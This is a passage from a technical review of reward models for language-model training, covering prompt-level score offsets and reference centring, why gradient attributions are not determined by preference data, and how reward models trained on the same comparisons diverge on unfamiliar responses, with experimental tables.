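- The permuted-mean model had the same targets, shuffled among the prompts.
- The no-mean model had no such target, and learned only the differences between ratings within each prompt.

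All three used the same base model, data order and number of updates. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained each at two sizes with five random seeds, then tested them on 1,123 new prompts.

| Model | Mean rating of responses kept, 1.7B | Accuracy within prompts, 1.7B | Mean rating of responses kept, 0.6B | Accuracy within prompts, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-mean | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
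| Permuted-mean | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| No-mean | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct-mean model's selection was rated 0.118 points higher than the no-mean model's (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and higher with every seed. It beat the permuted-mean model's selection by almost as much, so the benefit came from giving each prompt its correct mean rather than merely from having a target for the mean. For comparison, random selection gives 2.850 and sorting by the ratings themselves gives 3.808.

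The no-mean model was the most accurate within prompts at both sizes, yet it selected worse responses than the correct-mean model. Although the two differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, a developer who chose between them by the usual benchmark would pick the worse one for filtering.

A second experiment used HelpSteer2's preference pairs and included an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At 1.7B, the correct-mean model's selection was rated 0.180 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model's. When each model instead chose the best of four responses to every prompt, the advantage was 0.016, and its interval included zero. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from how the model compared responses to different prompts.

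### What centring takes away

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested the effect of removing levels from a finished reward model. For each prompt, they sampled twelve reference responses from two small language models and subtracted the average score of those responses from each candidate's score. This procedure, called reference centring, imposes much the same convention as the sum-to-zero penalties, but after training. It leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged.

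They applied the test to six published reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 378 HelpSteer prompts. They repeated it on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a response follows instructions.

| Reward model | Main training data | Rating of responses kept, raw scores | Rating of responses kept, centred | Change | Change in IFEval pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 3.274 | 2.941 | −0.333 | −0.096 |
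| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 3.240 | 2.976 | −0.264 | −0.087 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 3.203 | 3.055 | −0.148 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.331 | 3.203 | −0.128 | −0.059 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.280 | 3.130 | −0.150 | −0.101 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.313 | 3.247 | −0.066 | −0.107 |

Centring made every model select worse responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Random selection on these prompts gives 2.83, so the first Skywork model lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. On a third test, which measured how much of an article's content a summary covers, centring lowered the result for five of the six models and left ArmoRM's about the same.

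Centring lowered the average rating of the selected responses because it took fewer from prompts whose responses were all good. For the first Skywork model, it replaced half of the 454 responses selected. The responses it removed had an average rating of 3.31 and those it added averaged 2.65, which accounts for the whole loss: 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

A prompt's average score can be high because its responses are good or because the reward model has an arbitrary positive offset on that prompt, and subtracting the average removes both. On an easy prompt, the small language models' reference responses are good too, so a good candidate gets little credit after the subtraction. The result therefore shows that the raw levels contained more information than error for this task, but not that they were accurate.

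WildReward was trained on absolute labels, but its raw scores selected responses rated 3.24, no better than those selected by the Skywork models, which were trained on comparisons. Training on absolute labels guarantees that the data determine a level, but that level is only as relevant as the labels, and WildReward's labels came from users' reactions rather than helpfulness ratings.

### Why models trained only on pairs have useful levels

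The Skywork and Tulu results are surprising at first, since comparisons leave the offsets open. The matched training runs are cleaner evidence, because published models may have learned from undocumented data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred a no-mean model trained on HelpSteer2 pairs, whose loss also ignores offsets. Centring lowered its selection from 3.180 to 3.021, which removed nearly half its advantage over random selection. The useful part of its levels cannot have come from the loss, so it must have come from the network and its pretraining.

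Suppose, for example, that people dislike factual errors, and each error lowers a response's true score by 1.5. Prompt 1 has one response with no errors and another with one error, while prompt 2 has one response with one error and another with two. Comparisons within each prompt reveal a difference of 1.5 between its responses, but they are consistent with any offset for prompt 2.

If the reward is restricted to a single weight multiplied by the number of errors, the comparisons fix the weight at −1.5. The scores are then 0 and −1.5 for prompt 1, and −1.5 and −3 for prompt 2. This determines the level of prompt 2, but only because the restricted model assumes that an error lowers the reward by the same amount on every prompt, and people's choices provide no evidence for that assumption.

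The same reasoning applies to any reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. Comparisons determine the weights of features that vary among responses to the same prompt, and the model then applies those weights to every prompt. An offset can come only from features that stay constant within a prompt, such as the medicine entry in the earlier example. A real network can represent many more functions, but it starts from pretrained hidden states, in which errors on different topics may have similar representations, and adding an offset would not lower the comparison loss. Hong and colleagues describe a reward model as one set of parameters that replaces a separate Bradley–Terry model for each prompt. These shared parameters carry information from one prompt to another.

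Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that the levels are at least regular enough to be partly predicted from the prompt. They used three reward models trained on comparisons to score 32 responses from each of five language models to each of 4,000 prompts, and averaged the scores for each prompt and language model. They then fitted a linear model to predict this average from an embedding of the prompt alone, produced by an unrelated network. For one of the reward models, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance on new prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses.

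They offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference datasets contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push a network towards a single scale. Some responses, such as refusals, may also score low regardless of the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point.

Levels can be predictable without being correct, because an arbitrary offset that varied smoothly with the topic would be just as easy to predict. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model expected to answer it best, and this worked well. However, an offset changes every language model's expected reward on a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen, and the method's success is no evidence about whether the levels are correct.

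The human ratings in *Poolwise* are more informative. Across HelpSteer prompts, the six reward models' average scores correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 with the average ratings. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski computed the average score from half of each prompt's responses and the average rating from the other half, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Average ratings from the two halves correlated at only 0.38 with each other, so the models' levels came fairly close to predicting the average ratings as well as other ratings for the same prompt did.

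Much of the variation in scores between prompts is nevertheless uninformative. On HelpSteer2, ratings hardly differ between prompts, yet such differences made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, the scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. But their correlation with average ratings on HelpSteer fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the level therefore depends on the prompt's text.

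Some of the remainder looks like bias. In HelpSteer2, every published model tested scored responses to longer single-turn prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although people rated them about as highly as responses to shorter prompts. A filter based on raw scores would therefore remove too many responses to long prompts.

### When a better level is worth having

A model can estimate the level of each prompt well and still be poor at choosing between responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the agreement was about which prompts had good responses, which could also inflate the pooled correlations in *IR³*. Choosing the best of four responses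 by these scores gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would give.

Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. On another set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly revealed differences that separate ratings had missed, and raised the improvement from 21% to 61% of the maximum. This is a strong argument for adding ratings to comparisons instead of replacing comparisons with them, at least for developers who need both to filter data and to choose among responses.

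Whether better filtering then produces a better language model remains open. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data once by raw scores and once by centred scores. Only 30% of the responses chosen by either method were chosen by both. They trained a language model on each selection with DPO, and an AI judge preferred neither model. The experiment was probably too weak to detect a benefit, because both models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model before DPO training, and in one version of the test the judges seldom gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was reversed.

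## Whether scores on text can determine a gradient

Ordinary comparisons do not determine the overall level of the score for each prompt. Ratings, anchor labels and comparisons across prompts can determine it, but they cannot determine a gradient. People rate and compare text, while a gradient describes how the score changes as an embedding moves to points that do not correspond to any text. Whether preference data identify response gradients therefore depends on the score at those points.

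### Two functions that agree on every token

LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents each one as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Text uses only these 32,000 vectors, but the network can also compute a score for any vector between them.

In the simplest case, a response is one token from a vocabulary of two, with embeddings 0 and 1. The reward functions r(e) = e and r′(e) = e + sin(πe) give each token the same score, because sin(πe) is zero at both 0 and 1. No number of comparisons or ratings could tell the functions apart. However, their slopes are 1 and 1 + π cos(πe), which differ at both tokens.

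| | r(e) = e | r′(e) = e + sin(πe) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the token at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the token at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at 0 | 1 | 4.14 |
| Slope at 1 | 1 | −2.14 |
| Estimated change from replacing the token at 1 with the token at 0 | −1 | +2.14 |
| Actual change from that replacement | −1 | −1 |

The estimates are first-order, so they multiply the slope by the distance moved and assume that the slope is constant over that distance. Under r′, the estimate has the wrong sign, so an analyst would conclude that the token at 1 harms the response, although replacing it lowers the score.

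The same construction works for longer responses and larger embeddings. Choose any vector v and add to the reward the function

v · (e − e_t) · b(e),

where e_t is the embedding of the token at some position in the response, e is the embedding that varies at that position, and b is a smooth bump that equals 1 close to e_t and falls to 0 before it reaches any other token. The added function is zero at every token, so no score on text changes, but the gradient at e_t changes by v. Since v can be any vector, even complete data on all possible strings put no constraint on the response gradient. Without further assumptions about the network, it is as undetermined as the prompt gradient.

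The earlier derivation correctly shows that prompt offsets drop out of the response gradient, but equivalent reward functions can also differ in other ways. The same is true of rewards inferred from behaviour, because sampled responses are also text. In *IR³*, Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and aim only to find one that supports "stable, feature-level attributions", which they compute from sparse-autoencoder features rather than gradients.

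### What replacing a token measures

An analyst can avoid the problem by scoring a response, replacing one token with another, and scoring the result. Both texts respond to the same prompt, so the change in score is a reward difference, which enough comparisons identify. In the table, this difference is −1 under both functions. For example, changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a medical answer gives a second answer that annotators could compare with the first.

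A token has no single replacement effect, because the effect depends on which token replaces it. For example, "5 mg" may score much higher than "50 mg" but slightly lower than "10 mg". The analyst has to choose the alternative, and the result is specific to that choice.

The alternative also has to be something that people could judge. Many attribution methods replace a token with padding, which annotators never see. The network gives such a response a well-defined score, but ordinary preference data contain no information about it. People can, however, compare the original response with one in which the token is deleted or replaced with a real word.

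The main drawback is the amount of computation. Measuring one replacement for each token in a 500-token response takes 500 runs of the network beyond the original, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradient for every token. The difference matters when a developer scores many thousands of responses during training, but much less when someone audits a few.

### First-order estimates of token rewards

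Wu and colleagues use a method called P2T to divide a reasoning step's score among its tokens, and it shows how the two quantities can be confused. They define a token's influence using the scores at two real embeddings, the token's own and that of padding, but their gradient estimate also depends on how the network behaves between those embeddings.

Wu and colleagues judge the estimates by their effect on training, and report no comparison with the real effects of the replacements. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on final answers alone gave an average accuracy of 48.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Adding the score of each reasoning step raised it to 50.6%, and dividing that score among tokens raised it to 53.8%. The last gain suggests that the estimates contain useful information, but it does not show that they are close to the real effects. It also does not show that they usually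 have the right sign, because the revised method uses only their size.

The choice of replacement made a large difference:

| Replacement in the estimate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all token embeddings | 52.5% |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4% |
| Marker that ends a turn | 50.3% |

With the end-of-turn marker, dividing the score among tokens did no better than leaving it undivided. Wu and colleagues suggest that inserting this marker adds information instead of removing it, because the marker is closely tied to the completion of a response, which the reward model has learned to judge. They also point out that the average and the zero vector are artificial inputs, for which the first-order estimate may be less reliable. This second explanation is plausible, but a network can also behave unexpectedly between the vectors for two real tokens, as r′ does between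 0 and 1.

In the revised paper of October 2026, a variant that rewards tokens with positive estimates and penalises those with negative ones reached 52.6%, against 53.8% for the version that ignores signs. Wu and colleagues suspect an imbalance between positive and negative terms. This result might have tested the signs, but their CVPR version gives the same two figures for a comparison between the plain gradient and an integrated one. Until they explain the discrepancy, the figures are poor evidence about either question.

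In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang and colleagues use gradient times input, and justify it by noting that the attributions add up to a first-order estimate of the change from setting every embedding in the response to zero. This applies the approximation to a much larger change than replacing one token, and no text has all-zero embeddings.

Hu and colleagues also rely on a first-order model in DATC. From the gradient at the token that the policy chose, they predict the score for every other token b in the vocabulary as

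current score + gradient · (embedding of b − embedding of the chosen token).

The paper states that reading the results as rewards depends on this linear model. With a reward model for general preferences, P2T did about as well as GRPO without token weights. Its win rate was 36.4% on AlpacaEval, against 37.4% for GRPO, and 29.7% on Arena-Hard, against 28.5% for GRPO. The gains on mathematics therefore do not carry over automatically to reward models trained on preference comparisons.

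### When an attribution reveals nothing about nearby behaviour

Even if an analyst knew the correct attribution for a feature, it might not show what happens when the feature changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and the common forms of Shapley values. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

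They treat interpretation as a test between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Their Theorem 3.3 says that any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

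specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip achieves a total of 1. The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent.

For any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, the proof constructs a model that has both. This is possible because the attribution also depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, far from the input. In the table, for example, if the token at 0 is the baseline, a complete method must give the token at 1 an attribution of 1 under both functions, because each function's score rises by 1 between the two tokens. Yet increasing e slightly from 1 raises r and lowers r′.

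In this case the attribution also equals the effect of replacing one token with the other, so it correctly describes the effect of a change in the text. The two can differ when a response has two tokens. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and compare a + b with a + b + πb·sin(πa). The functions agree on all four possible responses. For the response a = b = 1, with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attribute 1 to each token under the first function, but −1 to a and 3 to b under the second. Scores on text therefore determine the total of 2, but not how integrated gradients divide it between the tokens.

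Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can be used to reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, if the changes are small enough. This result is of little use for text, because the nearest other token may be far outside the region where it holds.

Their experiments suggest that the failures also occur in trained networks. They trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they checked whether attributions could predict which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. None of the datasets contained text, so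 the size of the problem for reward models is unknown.

Their alternative is to evaluate the model repeatedly. To find out whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, one can sample n values in that range and check the output at each. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, this test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

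1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

In an example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90% of real effects. The calculation is simpler for text because there is no continuous range to search. One extra run gives the exact effect of one replacement in the network being tested, and 31,999 runs cover every possible replacement of one token with another from LLaMA 7B's vocabulary.

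### Whether gradients agree in practice

The bump function and sin(πe) show what the data permit, but an ordinary trained network may be much smoother. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, a first-order estimate for a replacement at distance d is wrong by at most Md²/2. In the two-token example, d is 1 and the true difference is 1, so the estimate must have the right sign if M is below 2. For r′, the slope changes by as much as π², or about 9.9, per unit. If every network that a developer might plausibly train has a small enough M, the scores on text nearly determine the estimates.

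Shared weights also help determine the gradient. If the score were linear in a token's embedding, the scores of 32,000 tokens would normally be more than enough to fix the 4,096 slopes. Real networks are not linear, but they use the same weights at a token's embedding and in the space around it, so training cannot easily change the score in one place without changing it in the other. These assumptions about networks might be accurate, but people's preferences provide no evidence for them.

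Classifiers can agree on outputs without agreeing on gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, found that language classifiers can agree on 98–99% of their predictions while their gradient maps highlight different words. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that classifiers with identical predictions can have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. These predictions are only labels, though, and a label constrains a network much less than a score does. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which two networks' losses stay close while the gradients of those losses diverge.

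To study how much gradients vary between ordinary training runs, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random initial weights of the layers on top. They used four datasets and four pretrained models, and considered only texts that both classifiers labeled the same way. For each text, they listed the quarter of tokens with the highest attributions under each classifier, then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose top layers they had replaced with random ones.

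| Attribution method | Overlap between two trained classifiers | Overlap between a trained classifier and its copy with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Gradient averaged over noisy inputs | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 68% means that the two lists share about four fifths of their tokens, while random lists would overlap by about 14%. Gradients from separate training runs therefore agree fairly well, and slightly better than Shapley values, which depend on the classifiers' outputs when tokens are hidden. If gaps between tokens were the main source of disagreement, we would expect the gradients to agree less than the Shapley values. Some of the disagreement probably arises because the classifiers give the same labels but not exactly the same probabilities.

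The last column weakens the case for gradients, because a trained classifier's gradients agreed just as well with those of a copy with untrained top layers. Most of the agreement must therefore come from the shared language model. Shapley values differed much more clearly between the trained classifiers and these copies. Several reward models built on one language model could likewise have similar gradients for reasons unrelated to people's preferences. Zafar and colleagues also ranked tokens by the length of the gradient vector, so their test could not detect opposite signs.

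One way to check this is to remove the shared starting point. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares ten BERT models pretrained from different initial weights. Gradient-based attributions were less consistent across the models than those from ALTI, the paper's own method, which tracks how information from different tokens mixes inside the network. Scoring larger units of text may also make attributions more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) tested two nearly equivalent classifiers and found that attributions to sentences were usually more stable than attributions to tokens. The top quarter of sentences by attribution was identical in 53% of cases.

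A gradient also correctly describes the network it is computed from, whether or not the data determine it. That description is what matters to someone who wants to find inputs that exploit a particular reward model, or to train a policy against it. DATC provides indirect evidence that such gradients can predict changes in scores on real text. On new prompts, the reward model gave the Qwen3-14B policy trained with DATC an average score of 13.35, compared with 10.87 for GRPO and 10.73 when Hu and colleagues shuffled the token weights. The policies answered the same prompts, so offsets do not affect this comparison. If the gradients had been unrelated to the scores of actual responses, using them to assign the weights should have worked no better than shuffling.

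### An experiment that would decide

No published experiment appears to compare response gradients across reward models trained on the same preference pairs. The closest is Zafar and colleagues' comparison of classifiers. One could test this directly by training several reward models on the same pairs with different random seeds, some from one pretrained language model and some from others. Beigi and colleagues already repeat their experiments with three seeds, so adding such a test to a study like theirs would take little extra training.

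The researchers would first confirm that the models assign similar reward differences to new pairs of responses. For each token in a set of responses, they would then use the gradient to make a first-order estimate of how the score would change if several real words replaced the token, and compute the actual changes. Because different language models have different embedding spaces, their gradient vectors are not directly comparable, but the estimated changes are. The researchers would compare signs and rankings so that differences in reward scale don't affect the result. They would also test a model with a randomly initialised head to measure how much agreement the pretrained network produces alone.

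If the models agreed about the effects of actual replacements but not about the gradient estimates, the gap between tokens would be a practical problem, and analysts should stop treating gradients as evidence about preferences. If they agreed about both, and the estimates matched the replacements, gradients would be a reasonable substitute that takes less compute, at least for models of that kind. If they disagreed even about the replacements, there would be a more basic problem, because the training data or the fit would not be good enough to determine the reward differences themselves.

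## Whether differences hold for responses unlike the training pairs

The proof that preferences determine reward differences assumes that the data cover every pair of responses to a prompt. Real datasets contain only one or a few pairs per prompt, while a language model in training keeps producing responses that nobody has compared. Its training depends on the scores the reward model gives those responses. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can be equally accurate on similar ones, but their predictions can still differ for other kinds of responses.

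### Chains of comparisons

Comparisons determine the difference between two responses only if a chain of comparisons links them. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that even a chain does not guarantee a finite estimate. Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 proved the exact condition, which *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states in terms of arrows between responses. An arrow runs from one response to another if at least one annotator preferred the first. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are finite, and unique once a convention fixes their level, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. Otherwise, as Butler and Whelan (2000) observe in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, some estimated probabilities can be 0 or 1, which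 means an infinite difference in reward. The typical preference pair fails this condition because it has a single label, and so an arrow in only one direction.

Estimates of a difference also become less precise as the chain gets longer. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) treat each comparison as an electrical resistor. They prove a bound on the error of a difference that grows with the effective resistance between the two items, plus a term that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. Each link in a chain adds resistance, while repeated comparisons and alternative routes reduce it. In the earlier example, 1,000 comparisons of A with B gave a standard error of about 0.08. For two responses separated by a chain of ten such links, it would be 0.26.

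A chain of comparisons can also be more precise than a direct comparison. Suppose one response's reward is 6 higher than another's. In 1,000 direct comparisons, people would choose the worse response only two or three times, and the standard error of the estimated difference would be 0.64. Spreading the same 1,000 comparisons over a chain of four links, each with a reward difference of 1.5, would reduce the standard error to 0.33.

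Preference datasets contain far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. For 100,000 responses, N log N is about 1.15 million, while a dataset that uses each response once has 50,000 comparisons. The learned scores therefore also depend on how the network generalizes across responses.

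### How a network scores a response that nobody compared

Suppose the hidden states φ(x, y) are fixed and training adjusts only the weights η of the linear head. Comparisons then determine the reward difference η · (φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2)) for each training pair. They also determine the reward difference for any new pair whose difference in hidden states is a weighted sum of the training differences, even if no chain of comparisons connects its two responses.

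For example, suppose the hidden state has two entries, the number of errors and the length in hundreds of words. In every training pair, one response has one error fewer and is 100 words longer, and people prefer that response with probability 0.818. The comparisons determine only that the weight on length minus the weight on errors is 1.5. The weight on errors could be −1.5 and the weight on length 0, or the weights could be 0 and 1.5. Both sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Now take a new pair in which one response has one error more and is 100 words longer. The first set of weights scores that response 1.5 lower than the other, and the second scores it 1.5 higher.

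Even with gradient descent, the ranking of the new pair depends on the random initial weights. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of a training difference, which here raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other. The sum of the two weights, which determines the ranking of the new pair, therefore stays at its initial value.

A real head has thousands of weights, and tens of thousands of training pairs probably vary at least a little in every direction. In directions where they vary little, the estimates are poor. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's reward differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is a smooth function of a known, fixed embedding and training comes close to the best fit. Their bound is an average over pairs like those in the data, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on a new kind of response.

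Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out what one training step does to a response outside the pair. With fixed hidden states and learning rate α, the new response's score changes by

α · (1 − σ(d)) · φ_new · (φ_c − φ_r),

where d is the current reward difference of the training pair and φ_c and φ_r are the hidden states of its chosen and rejected responses. The new score rises if φ_new is more closely aligned with φ_c than with φ_r. That alignment comes from the pretrained language model, so a reward model can extend people's choices to new wording only as well as its hidden states represent meaning.

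### Two ways to compute a reward from the same model

Razin and colleagues tested how much the form of the reward matters. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. Explicit reward models, the usual kind, have a linear head, while implicit ones use DPO's reward.

In a controlled test, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly, on both old and new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still got every pair right, while the implicit models got about 2% right, averaged over four language models and three random seeds. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models nearly always ranked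 the disagreeing response higher.

The reversal happens because a language model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, so making one wording more likely can make another wording with the same meaning less likely. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50%, while an explicit model can generalise if its hidden states are well organised. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) bases its definition of instability on similar reversals, in which an edit that preserves meaning flips the reward model's preference.

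Explicit models generalise better to some kinds of new responses but not others. In tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, explicit models did better on responses that the researchers had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. Both kinds of model were trained on the same comparisons, so differences in the training data cannot explain why their relative performance changed between new wording and new subjects.

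Razin and colleagues also ruled out the rival explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit and an explicit model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit model could not write a single correct route, but its accuracy at recognising them on new graphs was 99.3%, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

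### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

Reward models of the same form can also disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The first two tasks in the table used comparisons, and the third used labels on single responses.

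| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

These are average accuracies on held-out data, with the standard deviation across the 25 models. The models are about equally accurate, but on both comparison tasks and at every size, two models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Prompt offsets cannot explain this disagreement, because all 16 responses answer the same prompt.

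Eisenstein and colleagues had the other reward models score each model's choice, because two models might choose differently only when several responses are almost equally good, which would do little harm. Their sum-of-rewards penalty makes these scores comparable across models. Some drop in score is inevitable, because the top response out of 16 is often one that the selecting model happens to score too high. But the drop was clearly larger when the scoring model had a different pretraining seed than when it had the same one. Part of each model's error therefore came from pretraining, and fine-tuning again with a new seed did not remove it.

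The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning changed the responses. Every 2,000 steps of training on the summaries, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs could not have revealed this, because the new responses, unlike those pairs, do not resemble the reward models' training data.

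These T5 models are small and old by current standards, but seeds still affect results in more recent work. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a variation of 0.072 across five random seeds for reward models on the Ties category of the benchmark RewardBench 2, but only 0.008 across five runs with the same seed.

### What the base model contributes

If changing the seed leaves lasting differences, changing the base model, the language model from which a reward model starts, should leave larger ones. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They ranked one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", by the scores each model gave them. Llama-based models ranked words about achievement ("success", "skills") higher than Gemma-based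 models did, and words about relationships ("love", "friends") lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing.

Published reward models differ in their training data too, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons and settings for both. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing.

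They traced the gap to the language models themselves. Before any reward training, Llama already ranked achievement words higher by probability than Gemma did, and Gemma favoured relationship words. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, and for larger models. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, the difference in probabilities favoured "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma, and it tended to grow with model size.

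In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons rose, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000. But a model based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000, though their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its leanings.

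One-word answers are an extreme test, since preference data consist mostly of full responses and contain little direct evidence about whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love". The test is therefore useful for detecting the base model's influence, but it is a poor measure of how large that influence is on ordinary answers. Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the pretraining text. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment isolates pretraining better, but this one shows that the inherited differences can involve recognisable values.

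### Gaps that barely depend on the prompt

A familiar pair of responses can also appear under an unfamiliar prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a published 8-billion-parameter reward model and two of its training datasets. They replaced the prompt for each pair of responses with random others and recomputed the reward difference. The differences stayed centred near their original values, which suggests that the prompt had little effect on them.

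A network that ignores the prompt can fit the comparisons well, because the same pair of responses almost never appears under two prompts. Mao and colleagues use the term "prompt-free" for the part of a reward that depends only on the response. Unlike a prompt offset, this part does not cancel when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

To measure it for two responses, they find the number g for which

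average over prompts of σ(Δ(x) − g) = 1/2,

where Δ(x) is the reward difference under prompt x and the average gives more weight to prompts likely to produce those responses. If two equally likely prompts give differences of 2.5 and 0.5, then g is 1.5, and the prompt-related parts are +1 and −1.

A large prompt-free gap is not always a mistake. A clear, accurate answer may deserve a higher score than a garbled one under most prompts, and if neither response fits the new prompt, there may be no correct difference to compare with. Mao and colleagues ran a sharper test, using prompts that should reverse the preference. They took comparisons from a public dataset and added copies whose prompts also asked for a response as short, or as long, as possible. They chose the request so that the originally rejected response now fitted better, and swapped the labels. A reward model trained in the usual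 way on this mixture averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for one trained only on the original data. Although the new comparisons contained the information needed to learn when length matters, the model had largely learned a shortcut, which was to prefer the responses that the original annotators rejected.

Their remedy is to postpone updates on pairs that already have a large prompt-free gap. This raised the average on the mixture to 51.6%. With 300,000 ordinary comparisons and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the average from 72% to 82%. The method adds no human judgements, so the improvement came from changing which of the possible reward functions training produces.

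### Rewards inferred from a policy

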